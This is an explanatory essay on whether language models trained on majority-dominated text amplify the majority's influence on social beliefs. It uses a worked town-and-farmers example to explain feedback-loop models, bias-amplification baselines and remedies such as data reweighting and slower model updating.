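# Whether AI Trained on People's Beliefs Amplifies the Majority When the Majority Is Overrepresented in the Data

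## What the question asks and what counts as amplification

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text people have written. People consult the models, revise some of their beliefs and write more text, and developers train later models partly on that text. One group often supplies a larger share of the text than its share of the population. The question is whether, when that group is the majority, this feedback loop gives it more influence over what the whole society ends up believing than it would otherwise have had.

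Suppose a district has 800 people who live in a town and 200 who farm the valley below it. The farmers know that the valley road floods after two days of rain. The townspeople drive it on dry weekends and think it is safe all year. They also write nearly everything online about the district, so 95% of what an AI learns about the road comes from the town and 5% from the farms. A visitor asks the AI whether the road is safe in November.

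### The circuit

The feedback loop has four parts: who is in the data, what the model answers, who relies on the answers, and what goes back into the data.

The town makes up 80% of the district, which is its population share. Its training weight, the fraction of the AI's training input that comes from it, is 95%. The town is overrepresented, meaning that its training weight exceeds its population share. This can happen without anyone intending it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that some groups produce more content, are more visible online or draw more engagement. A platform may also reweight groups on purpose.

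The model's answers depend first on pretraining. The developer runs billions or trillions of passages through the model, has it predict each next word, and adjusts its internal connections after every error. If 95 of every 100 passages describe the road as safe, "safe" becomes the most likely continuation. A model with calibrated output, in which each view appears as often as it does in the training data, would then answer "safe" 95 times out of 100. A model that always gives its most likely answer would answer "safe" every time.

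In preference tuning, which follows pretraining, human raters compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters are a separate population with their own tastes, so tuning can make a view more or less common in the output than it was in the pretraining text.

An AI's answer has an effect only if someone believes it. Reliance is the weight a person gives the AI's answer when updating a belief, and it can differ between groups. A townsperson who asks the AI about the road hears what people in town already think. But if the farmers' grown children ask the AI instead of their parents, local knowledge starts to disappear from the valley.

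A retraining loop forms when a developer repeatedly updates a model, or builds its successors, using data that earlier versions produced or influenced. Some of that data is web text that people wrote after consulting an AI, and some is users' conversations with the AI. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of six American developers that by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the country's chatbot market, and finds that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports the same of every major provider.

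Double counting is a danger specific to feedback loops, and Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A person takes the AI's answer as independent confirmation, although the AI learned it partly from people like that person. The person grows more confident and expresses the belief more firmly, and the next version of the model learns from the firmer statement. In the district, a travel blogger who repeats the AI's answer adds another passage that calls the road safe, although still nobody has checked the road in the rain.

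### Three baselines

Amplification here means a rise in the majority's weight or share, which could be measured from any of three starting points.

If population share is the baseline, the AI amplifies the town when the town's view makes up more than 80% of its answers. This is the natural baseline for asking whether the AI's answers reflect the actual proportions of views in society. Amplification then includes every distortion that arises before the model is trained, such as farmers writing less because they have less time.

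The threshold rises to 95% if it is measured against the majority's share of the training data. Machine-learning researchers usually mean this comparison when they write about "bias amplification". The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to Zhao and colleagues' work on recognising what is happening in photographs, and notes that the comparison is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand what a fair distribution would be. But as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out, a score of zero means only that the model's predictions are as biased as the data. An AI that calls the road safe in 95 answers out of 100 would score zero.

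A group's share of the training data can depend on which examples are counted. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with the captioned pictures it was trained on. Women made up 10% of the generated engineers. In the training data, they made up 25% of the pictures whose captions mention an engineer, but 10% when only captions without a gender word were counted, so the model appears to amplify the majority only on the first count. The prompts contained no gender words either. The two counts differ because captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics contained a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

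Across 62 occupations, the average amplification, measured as extra distance from an even gender split, was 12.57 percentage points when the researchers used all the captions for each job as the baseline. It fell to 4.35 points when the baseline included only captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender word. When the researchers used the captions as prompts, it was 0.68 points overall and 2.05 for captions that left gender out. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the choice of comparison, though some remained after every correction. The choice of comparison would also matter in the district, because the town might supply 95% of everything written about the road but only 70% of what is written about the road in heavy rain.

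Neither of these baselines isolates the AI's effect, which has to be measured against the influence the majority would have had without it. A majority can outweigh its numbers even without AI, since a farmer meets townspeople more often than a townsperson meets farmers. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, for one set of values for segregation, reliance and updating speed, an 80% majority gets about 90% of the weight in the final consensus without AI and 91.5% with an AI whose data is 95% from the majority. The AI therefore accounts for roughly one point of the majority's 11.5-point excess over its share of the population.

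To compare the baselines, suppose that the AI, after preference tuning, calls the road safe in 92 out of 100 answers. Suppose also that before the AI existed, visitors asked at the town's tourist office and heard "safe" 97 times out of 100. For simplicity, assume that visitors believe whatever they hear.

| Baseline | Majority view at the baseline | Majority view with the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
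| Population share | 80% | 92% | Amplification of 12 points |
| Share of the training data | 95% | 92% | Reduction of 3 points |
| Influence without the AI | 97% | 92% | Reduction of 5 points |

Now suppose visitors used to ask anyone they met along the way, and heard "safe" 85 times out of 100. The last row would then show an amplification of 7 points, although the AI's output is the same. We need that row to judge how AI changes what a society believes. It is also the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe the same society with and without AI.

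### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether the road floods is a question of fact, so the farmers' 5% of the text is evidence. An AI that ignores it gives visitors a false answer.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they recalled only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Those who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not produce the right answer, because both groups were about equally confident.

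A majority vote can be less accurate than one person's judgment. The same researchers had art professionals estimate prices, and for a work worth $100,000 the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Every professional knew that most artworks are cheap, and a vote counts that shared knowledge again for each voter. Similarly, the 800 townspeople's reports of seeing no flood on their dry weekends are together close to a single observation.

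Prelec and colleagues recovered some of what the minority knew. They asked each person to predict how others would vote, then chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. This cut errors by 21.3% relative to majority vote across 490 questions. But the method needs those predictions, which ordinary web text seldom contains in usable form.

Population share is therefore a poor target for many questions of fact. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "efficient benchmark" for the belief a society would reach if every person's initial information counted equally. Population share matches this benchmark only because they assume that everyone's information is equally good. When only one group has first-hand information on a topic, their benchmark averages that group's information alone, so the farmers get all the weight on the question of the road. An AI that exactly matched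 the district's 80 to 20 split would mislead four visitors in five.

Majorities can still be reliable. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) restates, holds that a majority vote can come close to perfect accuracy if there are enough voters, they judge independently, and each is right more often than not. If 101 people err independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* stresses that errors cancel only if people make different mistakes.

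Where the conditions hold, following the majority improves accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that the majority verdict of independent dermatologists diagnoses skin cancer more accurately than the best single dermatologist. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. An AI that turns a 60% majority for the correct answer into a 98% share of its output has amplified the majority and helped its users. The retraining loop threatens the independence condition in particular, because a passage that copies an earlier AI answer counts as another vote even though no one new has judged the question.

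Whether the district should spend its money on raising the road or on a swimming pool is a question of value. No measurement would show that the townspeople who want the pool are mistaken, but the farmers can ask to be represented fairly. Researchers discuss this as pluralistic alignment. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) explains that pluralistic alignment gives up the usual assumption in machine learning that each task has a single true answer.

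People can disagree about what counts as fair. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives answers in roughly the proportions found in a population, so 80 answers in 100 would favor the pool. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out every reasonable perspective. This could give the farmers half the space in every answer. The townspeople would then get much less space than their share of the population, but they would have little reason to object. Under steerable pluralism, the model takes up whichever perspective the context calls for, and no overall proportion applies.

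As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, a developer also has to say whether success is defined by the judgments of the whole population, a region or a subgroup. The farmers are a fifth of the district, but they may well be most of the people who need the road in winter.

Questions of fact and value are not always easy to separate. Qiu and colleagues distinguish them by how a population may go wrong. It may converge on false beliefs where there is an objective truth, such as geocentrism, and on harmful beliefs where there is none, such as racism. But an AI could represent a racist society's views in exact proportion, so judging a belief harmful requires a standard beyond comparing shares. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes a wrong that involves both fact and value, in which a model magnifies socially biased viewpoints from its training data and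 so damages people's trust in marginalised groups. If the AI's answers lead visitors to dismiss what farmers tell them, the visitors are misinformed and the farmers lose credibility.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

A formal model can cover all four links at once, but its values for reliance and segregation are assumptions. In a training experiment, researchers set the mix of data, so they can measure exactly how a model answers when the majority's share is 95%, but the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would believe those answers. Where developers have released training data, audits can count who is represented in it. Audits of outputs compare a model's answers with surveys of a population. They can show that the answers depart from population shares, but without access to the training data they can seldom show whether the data or the tuning caused the difference.

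Experiments with people measure how much they rely on AI, and a control group that works without AI provides a baseline, though only for the minutes or weeks the experiment lasts. Records from deployed systems cover real use over longer periods and provide evidence about who relies on AI and what goes back into training, but they rarely include a comparable population that hasn't used AI.

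## Theory: when an AI trained on beliefs gives the majority more influence

Acemoglu and colleagues model how beliefs settle when people learn only from each other, which gives a baseline without AI. They then add an AI that trains on those beliefs and feeds its answers back to people. If both groups rely on the AI equally, it raises the majority's influence when the majority's training weight is above the influence it would have had without AI, and lowers it when the weight is below. Segregation gives a majority more influence than its numbers alone would, so an AI can overrepresent the majority in its training data and still leave it with less influence than it would have without AI.

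The share of the training data at which the majority gains influence changes when the two groups rely on the AI unequally. If almost no one outside the minority uses the AI, the majority can gain influence even when the data exactly match the population's proportions.

### People learning from each other

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the underlying model of learning, which represents each opinion as a number. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains that each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbors', using weights that never change. People in the model do not correct for hearing the same observation twice.

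Suppose the 1,000 people of the district have each seen some of the traffic on the valley road and estimate how many vehicles use it each day. The townspeople's estimates average 500 and the farmers' average 400. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that all the initial estimates are equally reliable and that nobody makes any further observations, so any later change of mind comes from other people.

In symbols, p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs in round t, and T is a table with a row for each person, showing how much weight that person gives to everyone else. Each row adds up to 1. One round of conversation is

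p(t+1) = T p(t)

Everyone's beliefs converge on a single number as long as each person can influence every other, directly or through a chain of contacts, and beliefs do not cycle forever. That number is a weighted average of the initial beliefs. A person's influence on this final belief is their weight in the average, and a group's influence is the sum of its members' weights.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply this to two groups by assuming that people listen equally to all their contacts, and that two people from the same group are h times more likely to be in contact than two people from different groups. They call h homophily. Suppose h is 5, with a 5% chance that two people from the same group are in contact and a 1% chance for a townsperson and a farmer. A typical townsperson then has about 40 contacts in town and 2 on the farms, while a typical farmer has about 8 in town and 10 on the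 farms.

With k for the size ratio, which is 4 in the district, the weights are:

| Listener | Weight on townspeople | Weight on farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Townsperson | hk/(hk+1) = 0.952 | 1/(hk+1) = 0.048 |
| Farmer | k/(h+k) = 0.444 | h/(h+k) = 0.556 |

After one round, the townspeople's average has fallen only from 500 to 495, while the farmers' has risen from 400 to 444. After three rounds the averages are 492 and 478, and everyone eventually settles on an estimate of 490. The efficient benchmark, which counts every initial estimate equally, is 480. The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and this benchmark, about 10 vehicles in this example.

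### Why segregation favors the majority

A consensus of 490 means that the town's initial estimates got about 90% of the weight, because in this network a group's influence is proportional to its total number of contacts. The 800 townspeople have 42 contacts each, or 33,600 in total. The 200 farmers have 18 each, or 3,600 in total. The town therefore has 33,600 of the 37,200 contacts, or 90.3%. Each townsperson has 2.3 times as much influence as each farmer.

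The general formula for the majority's influence without AI, which can be called s, is

s = (hk² + k) / (hk² + h + 2k)

If the groups mix freely (h = 1), this simplifies to k/(k+1), which is the majority's population share of 0.8. Everyone then has the same number of contacts and the same influence. The extra 10 points at h = 5 come entirely from segregation. People mostly know others in their own group, so members of the larger group have more contacts.

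This result assumes that a person's influence depends on how many contacts they have, as it does when people weigh all their contacts equally and never reconsider those weights. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) examines a setting in which the truth keeps changing and the rule for weighing neighbors is not fixed in advance. In that setting, a person's influence depends much more on the quality of their information than on how many neighbors they have. If townspeople noticed that some farmers watch the road all day and gave them more weight, s would be lower than 0.903, and the town's share of the AI's data would need to be smaller to avoid amplification.

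### Adding the AI

The AI in the model is an aggregator. It has no information of its own, and it produces one number, which everyone can see. In each round it takes a weighted average of current beliefs:

m(t) = α × (average belief in the majority) + (1 − α) × (average belief in the minority)

Here α is the majority's training weight. The AI's first answer, a(1), is the average of initial beliefs, m(0). After that, the AI blends its previous answer with the new average:

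a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) m(t)

The retention ρ is the share of its previous output that the AI keeps. People blend what they hear from their contacts with the AI's answer:

new belief = (1 − β) × (average belief of contacts) + β × a(t)

At a reliance (β) of 0.3, a person takes 30% of each new belief from the AI and the rest from conversation.

Suppose everyone in the district has a reliance of 0.3, retention is 0.5, and the AI's data matches the population, so that α = 0.8. The AI's first answer is 480, which is the efficient benchmark. The first round of conversation has moved the townspeople's average to 495 and the farmers' to 444. In the second round people also hear the AI, and the averages become 489 for the townspeople and 471 for the farmers.

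The AI then updates, and its answer rises to about 483. It still gives the farmers 20% of the weight, but they have been talking to townspeople, so their estimates now partly repeat the town's. Everyone, including the AI, therefore ends up at 485. Without AI they would have reached 490, so an AI trained on representative data halves the gap to 480 but does not close it.

Theorem 1 of Acemoglu and colleagues gives the final consensus for any network:

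consensus = (α + zT) p(0) / (1 + sum of z)

z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹

In this general version, α is a list of training weights, one for each person. The diagonal of the matrix B contains each person's reliance, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

The consensus is a weighted average of the AI's first answer and people's beliefs after their first round of conversation. The AI's first answer has a weight of 1, and z lists the people's weights. Each later answer from the AI comes partly from its previous answer and partly from the people in its data. Those people's beliefs come partly from the AI and partly from their contacts, whose beliefs come from the AI and from other contacts. The inverse matrix adds up all such chains of influence, whatever their length, and a person has a large entry in z if many chains pass through them.

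When everyone has the same reliance, the entries of z add up to (1 − ρ)/β. In the district, this sum is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, so the AI's first answer gets 1/2.67, or 37.5%, of the weight in the consensus. An AI with no information of its own still has a large effect, because it changes how much weight each person's information gets.

The versions of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper dated March 25 and April 7, 2026 contain the same model, theorem and formulas for two groups.

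### The dividing line

To measure influence, Acemoglu and colleagues set the initial belief to 1 for everyone in the majority and 0 for everyone in the minority. The consensus then equals the majority's weight. They give formulas but no worked examples, so the district's numbers come from putting values into those formulas.

Their proof that heavily majority-weighted data worsens learning contains an expression for the majority's weight when both groups have the same reliance:

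weight = [(1 − ρ)(hk² + k) + αK] / [(1 − ρ)(hk² + h + 2k) + K]

K = β[(1 + β − ρ)h²k + hk² + h + (1 − β + ρ)k]

Without the terms in K, this fraction is s, the majority's influence without AI. Without the other terms, it is α. The whole expression is therefore a weighted average of the two, although the paper does not write it that way:

weight = (1 − w)s + wα

w = K / [(1 − ρ)(hk² + h + 2k) + K]

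The AI's pull, w, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the AI moves the majority's weight from s towards α. Compared with the same society without AI, the AI amplifies the majority exactly when α is greater than s.

In the district, with β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, K is 50.94 and the other term in the denominator is 46.5, so w is 0.523. If 80% of the AI's data comes from the town, the town's weight is 0.477 × 0.903 + 0.523 × 0.8 = 0.849, which is 5.4 percentage points lower than without the AI. If 95% of the data comes from the town, its weight is 0.928, which is 2.4 points higher than without the AI.

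The pull is 0.148 larger than the 0.375 that the AI's first answer receives, because the AI also gives the people it learns from more influence in later conversations.

The table shows the town's weight for several levels of reliance. Without AI it would be 0.903 in every case.

| Reliance (β) | 80% of data from the town | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.915 |
| 0.3 | 0.849 | 0.875 | 0.928 |
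| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.868 | 0.935 |

In the middle column, the town is mildly overrepresented, with 80% of the people but 85% of the data. Its influence still falls at every level of reliance. At a reliance of 0.3, it falls from 0.903 to 0.875, and the learning gap shrinks by more than a quarter. Farmers would have more influence if the data were representative, but they still gain because the AI partly replaces conversations in which they are even more underrepresented. Townspeople get only about 5% of their information from farmers, who supply 15% of the AI's data.

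Relying more on the AI strengthens its effect in whichever direction it already works. Raising reliance from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the town's weight when 80% of the data comes from the town, but raises it when 95% does. Slower updating also increases the AI's influence, because its first answer lasts longer.

An audit that finds a group overrepresented in training data can therefore establish amplification in this third sense only when combined with an estimate of s. In a society with little segregation, s is close to the majority's population share, so almost any overrepresentation amplifies. Because s is never below that share, an AI whose data represents the majority proportionally or underrepresents it cannot raise the majority's influence under equal reliance.

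### How segregation changes the result

Proposition 2 gives a training weight beyond which the AI amplifies the majority however segregated the society is. Again assuming equal reliance, Acemoglu and colleagues show that if

α > k² / (k² + 1)

the learning gap is always larger with the AI than without it, and it grows as segregation increases. For a size ratio of 4 the threshold is 16/17, or 0.941.

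As segregation becomes extreme, s approaches this threshold. When almost all contacts are within groups, each person's number of contacts is proportional to the size of their group, so the group's total contacts, and therefore its influence, are proportional to the square of its size. An 80% majority is four times as large as the minority, so it has 16 times the influence, or 16/17 of the total. No degree of segregation can give it more than that, so an AI with a training weight above 16/17 must increase the majority's influence.

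The threshold describes very strong segregation, but with some contact between the groups. Without AI, the groups would never reach a consensus if they had no contact, and they reach one slowly when contact is rare. At h = 5, about half of the disagreement between the groups disappears in each round of conversation, but at h = 100 only about 4% does.

The table shows the town's weight for several levels of segregation, with a reliance of 0.3 and a retention of 0.5.

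| Homophily (h) | No AI | AI with 80% of data from the town | AI with 95% of data from the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.833 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.849 | 0.928 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.834 | 0.945 |

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that segregation and unbalanced training data reinforce each other. The last column supports this for the total learning gap, since the town's weight moves further from 0.8 as segregation rises. But the AI's own contribution shrinks from 5.6 points when the groups mix freely to 2.4 points at h = 5 and 1.4 points at h = 20, because the majority already dominates in a highly segregated society.

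The two measures can suggest different priorities, because beliefs are most distorted in segregated societies, but a skewed AI adds the most distortion in well-mixed ones. The AI with representative data has more effect in segregated societies. It makes no difference when the groups mix freely, but at h = 20 it cuts the town's weight by almost 10 points.

Proposition 2 states a sufficient condition. When the town's share of the training data is between 0.8 and 0.941, whether the AI amplifies the town's influence depends on how segregated the society is. An AI with 92% of its data from the town amplifies the town's influence if h is below about 9.3 and reduces it if h is higher. The same model could therefore amplify the majority's influence in one country and reduce it in another with the same population shares.

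### Who relies on the AI

All these results assume that townspeople and farmers rely on the AI equally. The general formula of Acemoglu and colleagues allows the two groups to differ, and comparing α with s is then not enough to tell whether the AI amplifies the majority. The table keeps h = 5 and ρ = 0.5 and varies who uses the AI. Its last column gives the training weight above which the AI amplifies the majority.

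| Town's reliance | Farmers' reliance | Town's weight, 80% of data from the town | Town's weight, 95% | Amplification begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.826 | 0.928 | 0.915 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.849 | 0.928 | 0.903 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.926 | 0.868 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.747 |

With representative data, the town's weight is 0.826 when the townspeople are the heavy users and 0.883 when the farmers are. The weights differ because the AI replaces conversations with contacts. Farmers supply about 5% of what a townsperson hears from contacts but 20% of what the AI has learned, so townspeople who switch to the AI get more of the farmers' information. Other farmers supply 56% of what a farmer hears from contacts, so farmers who switch to the AI get less of it.

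Most of the difference between 0.826 and 0.883 comes from the change in the townspeople's reliance on the AI. If the farmers' reliance stays at 0.3 and the town's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the town's weight rises from 0.831 to 0.881. If the town's reliance stays at 0.3 and the farmers' rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the town's weight rises only from 0.845 to 0.852. The farmers' reliance has less effect because farmers are few and most of the information that forms the consensus passes through the town.

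When 95% of the data comes from the town, townspeople get no more of the farmers' information from the AI than from their contacts. Heavier use by either group then raises the town's weight. Increasing the townspeople's reliance on the AI from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the weight from 0.921 to 0.932, and the same increase in the farmers' reliance raises it from 0.923 to 0.931, with the other group's reliance held at 0.3 in each case. Who uses the AI matters much less than when the data is representative, as the small differences in the table's fourth column show.

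The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which only the farmers use the AI. The town's weight rises from 0.903 to 0.909 even though the AI's data is representative. The farmers replace a source made up mostly of farmers with one made up mostly of townspeople, while the townspeople don't use the AI and so aren't exposed to the farmers' beliefs through it. The effect is only about half a percentage point, but it shows that representative data does not rule out amplification. In this case, the AI amplifies the town's influence whenever more than 74.7% of its data comes from the town, however much the farmers rely on it.

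Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the more the majority relies on the AI, the more the training data can overrepresent the majority before the AI amplifies the majority's influence. Their model does not specify which group relies on AI more.

### From influence to accuracy

More influence for the majority does not by itself make a society's beliefs much less accurate. The effect on the consensus also depends on how far apart the two groups' initial averages are. With two groups, the learning gap is

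learning gap = (majority's weight − population share) × (difference between the groups' initial averages)

ignoring the sign. In the district the averages were 100 vehicles apart. With 95% of the data from the town, the gap is 0.128 × 100, or about 13 vehicles, compared with 10 without AI.

The model assumes that everyone's initial estimate is unbiased and that errors are independent, so each group's average should be close to the truth, and a difference of 100 between them would be very unlikely. If individual estimates typically miss by 200 vehicles, the averages of 800 townspeople and 200 farmers would typically differ by about 16. The AI's skewed data would then leave the consensus about 2 vehicles from the benchmark. With 80 million townspeople and 20 million farmers, the averages would differ by about a twentieth of a vehicle, and no weighting of them could do noticeable harm.

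This follows a general result from *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010), which shows that the opinions of a large society converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero as the society grows. The paper identifies prominent groups as one obstacle to convergence. In the two-group model, each person's influence does approach zero as the population grows. Even with 95% of the data from the town, a townsperson has about 0.12% of the total influence and a farmer about 0.04%.

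An AI could break this condition if a few people wrote much of its training data because, under Theorem 1, they gain influence in proportion to their individual training weights, in addition to any they have through their contacts. If one blogger supplied 10% of what the AI learned about the road, the blogger's mistakes would not cancel out, however large the district became. Overrepresenting a large group of independent observers is much less dangerous to accuracy than overrepresenting a handful of authors.

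The majority's extra influence matters for accuracy mainly when members of a group make the same mistake, for example if townspeople overestimate the traffic because they all drive on weekends, when the road is busy. But shared mistakes also undermine the efficient benchmark. The best estimate would give the town and the farms half the weight each if individual errors had averaged out and each group had one shared error, equally large on average and independent of the other group's. A weight of 0.8 for the town would then already be too much, and an AI that reduced the town's weight from 0.903 to 0.849 would leave most of the excess.

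For questions of value, the weights matter in their own right. Suppose townspeople want to spend 20% of the district's budget on the road and farmers want 80%. The consensus is a compromise, and the weights determine how much say the farmers have in it. Equal influence for each person would give the farmers 20% of the weight. Without AI they get 9.7%. If both groups have a reliance of 0.3, an AI with representative data raises this to 15.1%, and an AI with 95% of its data from the town lowers it to 7.2%.

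### What counts as the training weight

The AI in the theoretical model always reports the average of what it learns, so it adds no amplification relative to its training data. A real language model may turn an 85% share of the data into a larger share of its answers. The figure to compare with s is then closer to the majority's share of the output than to its share of the data. If a model trained on 85% town text answered as though it had learned from 95%, the town's weight in the district would be about 0.928 instead of 0.875, and the AI would amplify the town's influence instead of reducing it, with the same training data. A model that gave minority views more space than they had in its data would lower the town's weight.

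## Theory: whether reweighting, slower updating or local systems help

A developer who wanted to limit the majority's influence could change the mix of the training data, update the AI more slowly, or replace one AI with several specialised local systems. Acemoglu and colleagues analyse all three in the same model. Reweighting can close the learning gap completely, but the right weight depends on how segregated the society is and how much people use the AI. Slower updating strengthens whatever effect the training weight already has, good or bad. Local systems perform best, but the model's assumptions favour them.

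### Reweighting when the society is known

If the developer knows how segregated the district is and how much each group relies on the AI, Proposition B.1 of Acemoglu and colleagues guarantees a range of training weights that leave the consensus closer to the efficient benchmark than it would be without AI. The AI amplifies the majority if the weights are above this range. If they are below it, the AI overcorrects so much that the consensus is further from the benchmark on the minority's side than it was on the majority's side without AI.

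When both groups have the same reliance, the band follows from the weighted-average formula, in which the AI moves the majority's weight a fraction w of the way from s, its influence without AI, to the training weight α. With c for the majority's population share:

top of the band = s

best weight = s − (s − c)/w

bottom of the band = s − 2(s − c)/w, or zero if this is negative

In the district, with h = 5, a reliance of 0.3 and a retention of 0.5, the town's weight has to fall by 0.103, from s = 0.903 to the benchmark of 0.8. The AI moves the weight only 52.3% of the way from s to α, so α, the share of the AI's data that comes from the town, has to be 0.197 below s, at 0.706. The best data therefore underrepresents the town, to offset conversations that overrepresent it.

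| Reliance (β) | Band of helpful training weights | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.059 to 0.903 | 0.481 |
| 0.3 | 0.508 to 0.903 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 | 0.595 to 0.903 | 0.749 |

A lightly used AI needs data tilted strongly towards the farmers to have the desired effect. A weight of 0.481 is perfect at a reliance of 0.1, but if people come to like the AI and their reliance rises to 0.3, the same weight falls below the band and is worse than having no AI. The developer would have to move the data back towards the town as use grew, which makes the remedy hard to maintain.

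### Tilting the data towards the minority

Proposition 3 covers stronger corrections, in which the minority supplies more than half of the data. If reliance is low enough, an AI trained on such data helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

The table shows the town's weight for a reliance of 0.1 and a retention of 0.5. The benchmark is 0.8 throughout.

| Homophily (h) | No AI | 30% of data from the town | 70% | 80% |
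|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.817 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.854 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 0.937 | 0.545 | 0.791 | 0.853 |

At h = 1.2, the town's influence is only 1.7 points above its population share, and an AI with 30% of its data from the town pushes it to 7.2 points below. At h = 5, the same AI cuts the error from 10.3 points to 4.4. At h = 50, it increases the error from 13.7 points to 25.5, leaving a fifth of the population with 45% of the influence. For these values, the AI reduces the error when h is between about 1.8 and 18.

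The failure at high segregation occurs because the AI's influence grows. When townspeople and farmers seldom talk, the AI becomes the main channel between them, and w rises towards 1. The town's weight then approaches the training weight, here 0.3. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this as cross-group contact becoming too weak to limit the AI's influence.

When reliance is 0.2 instead of 0.1, an AI with 30% of its data from the town is worse than no AI at every level of segregation. The proof's cutoff for reliance is about 0.066 for these values, but the pattern still appears at 0.1, so the cutoff is stricter than necessary.

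The proposition is a reason to avoid strong tilts, but the 70% column shows that a mild tilt is much safer. With a reliance of 0.1, the mild tilt is better than having no AI at every level of segregation above about h = 1.1. As segregation becomes extreme, the town's weight approaches 0.941 without AI and the training weight α with it, so any α between 0.659 and 0.941 helps. That range includes 0.7 but is far above 0.3.

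### What slower updating does

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that when a developer doesn't know how segregated a society is, slow updating makes it easier to find a training weight that works. However, slow updating doesn't reduce amplification in their model when the data is badly skewed.

The table returns to a reliance of 0.3 and h = 5, where the town's weight without AI is 0.903.

| Retention (ρ) | AI's pull (w) | 30% of data from the town | 80% | 95% |
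|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.427 | 0.645 | 0.859 | 0.923 |
| 0.5 | 0.523 | 0.588 | 0.849 | 0.928 |
| 0.9 | 0.809 | 0.415 | 0.820 | 0.941 |

The pull grows as the AI updates more slowly, because its first answer lasts longer. With representative data, slow updating brings the town's weight closer to 0.8. When 95% of the data comes from the town, slow updating raises the weight from 0.923 to 0.941, and when 30% does, it makes the overcorrection worse.

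In the limit of slower updating, the AI never updates. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) examines this case with a "bot", a member of the network whose opinion never changes. Everyone in a connected network eventually adopts the bot's opinion. An AI with a retention close to 1 has almost the same effect, and the majority's weight comes very close to α whatever people say to each other.

Fast updating has a limited effect when both groups rely on the AI equally, because the majority's weight then stays between s and α at any updating speed. This also means that, under equal reliance, data in proportion to the population beats having no AI at every speed and every level of segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues' main result about speed, which they describe as a loop that feeds a society's distortions back to it through rapid retraining, therefore depends on the two groups relying on the AI to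 different degrees.

### Searching for a weight that works everywhere

That result, Theorem 2, concerns a developer who must choose one training weight without knowing the society. Acemoglu and colleagues define the robust improvement set as the training weights that do better than having no AI for every level of segregation in a given range and every pair of reliances between 0 and 1. They prove that this set contains an interval of weights for a developer to aim at when retention is above a threshold, but not when it is below, and that the threshold is at least one half.

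The theorem assumes that the range of segregation starts above h = 2k and extends beyond h = 20k. For the district, where k = 4, it has to start above 8 and extend beyond 80. At h = 80, farmers supply 0.3% of what a townsperson hears from contacts, and townspeople supply about 5% of what a farmer hears.

An example with h = 80, a retention of 0.5 and representative data shows why no weight works under fast updating. Without AI, the town's weight is 0.939. If only the farmers use the AI, with a reliance of 0.5, the town's weight rises to 0.989, because the AI replaces much of what they used to hear from other farmers. If only the townspeople use the AI, at the same reliance, the town's weight falls to 0.459. In that case, the farmers ignore the AI and change their minds very slowly, so they act much like the bot, while the AI keeps passing their beliefs to the townspeople.

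Correcting one of these cases makes the other worse. When only the farmers use the AI, it amplifies the town's influence if at least 13.4% of its data comes from the town. When only the townspeople use it and they rely on it almost completely, it overcorrects if that share is 93.2% or less. No training weight avoids both problems under these two patterns of reliance, which are the extremes that the proof uses.

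Slow updating reconciles them because it makes the outcome depend mostly on the AI's first answer and much less on who listens to it. For segregation between 8 and 80, the formulas in the proof give a retention threshold of about 0.98. The first weight that works across this range is about 0.72, which mildly underrepresents the town. Representative data works across the range only when retention is above about 0.99.

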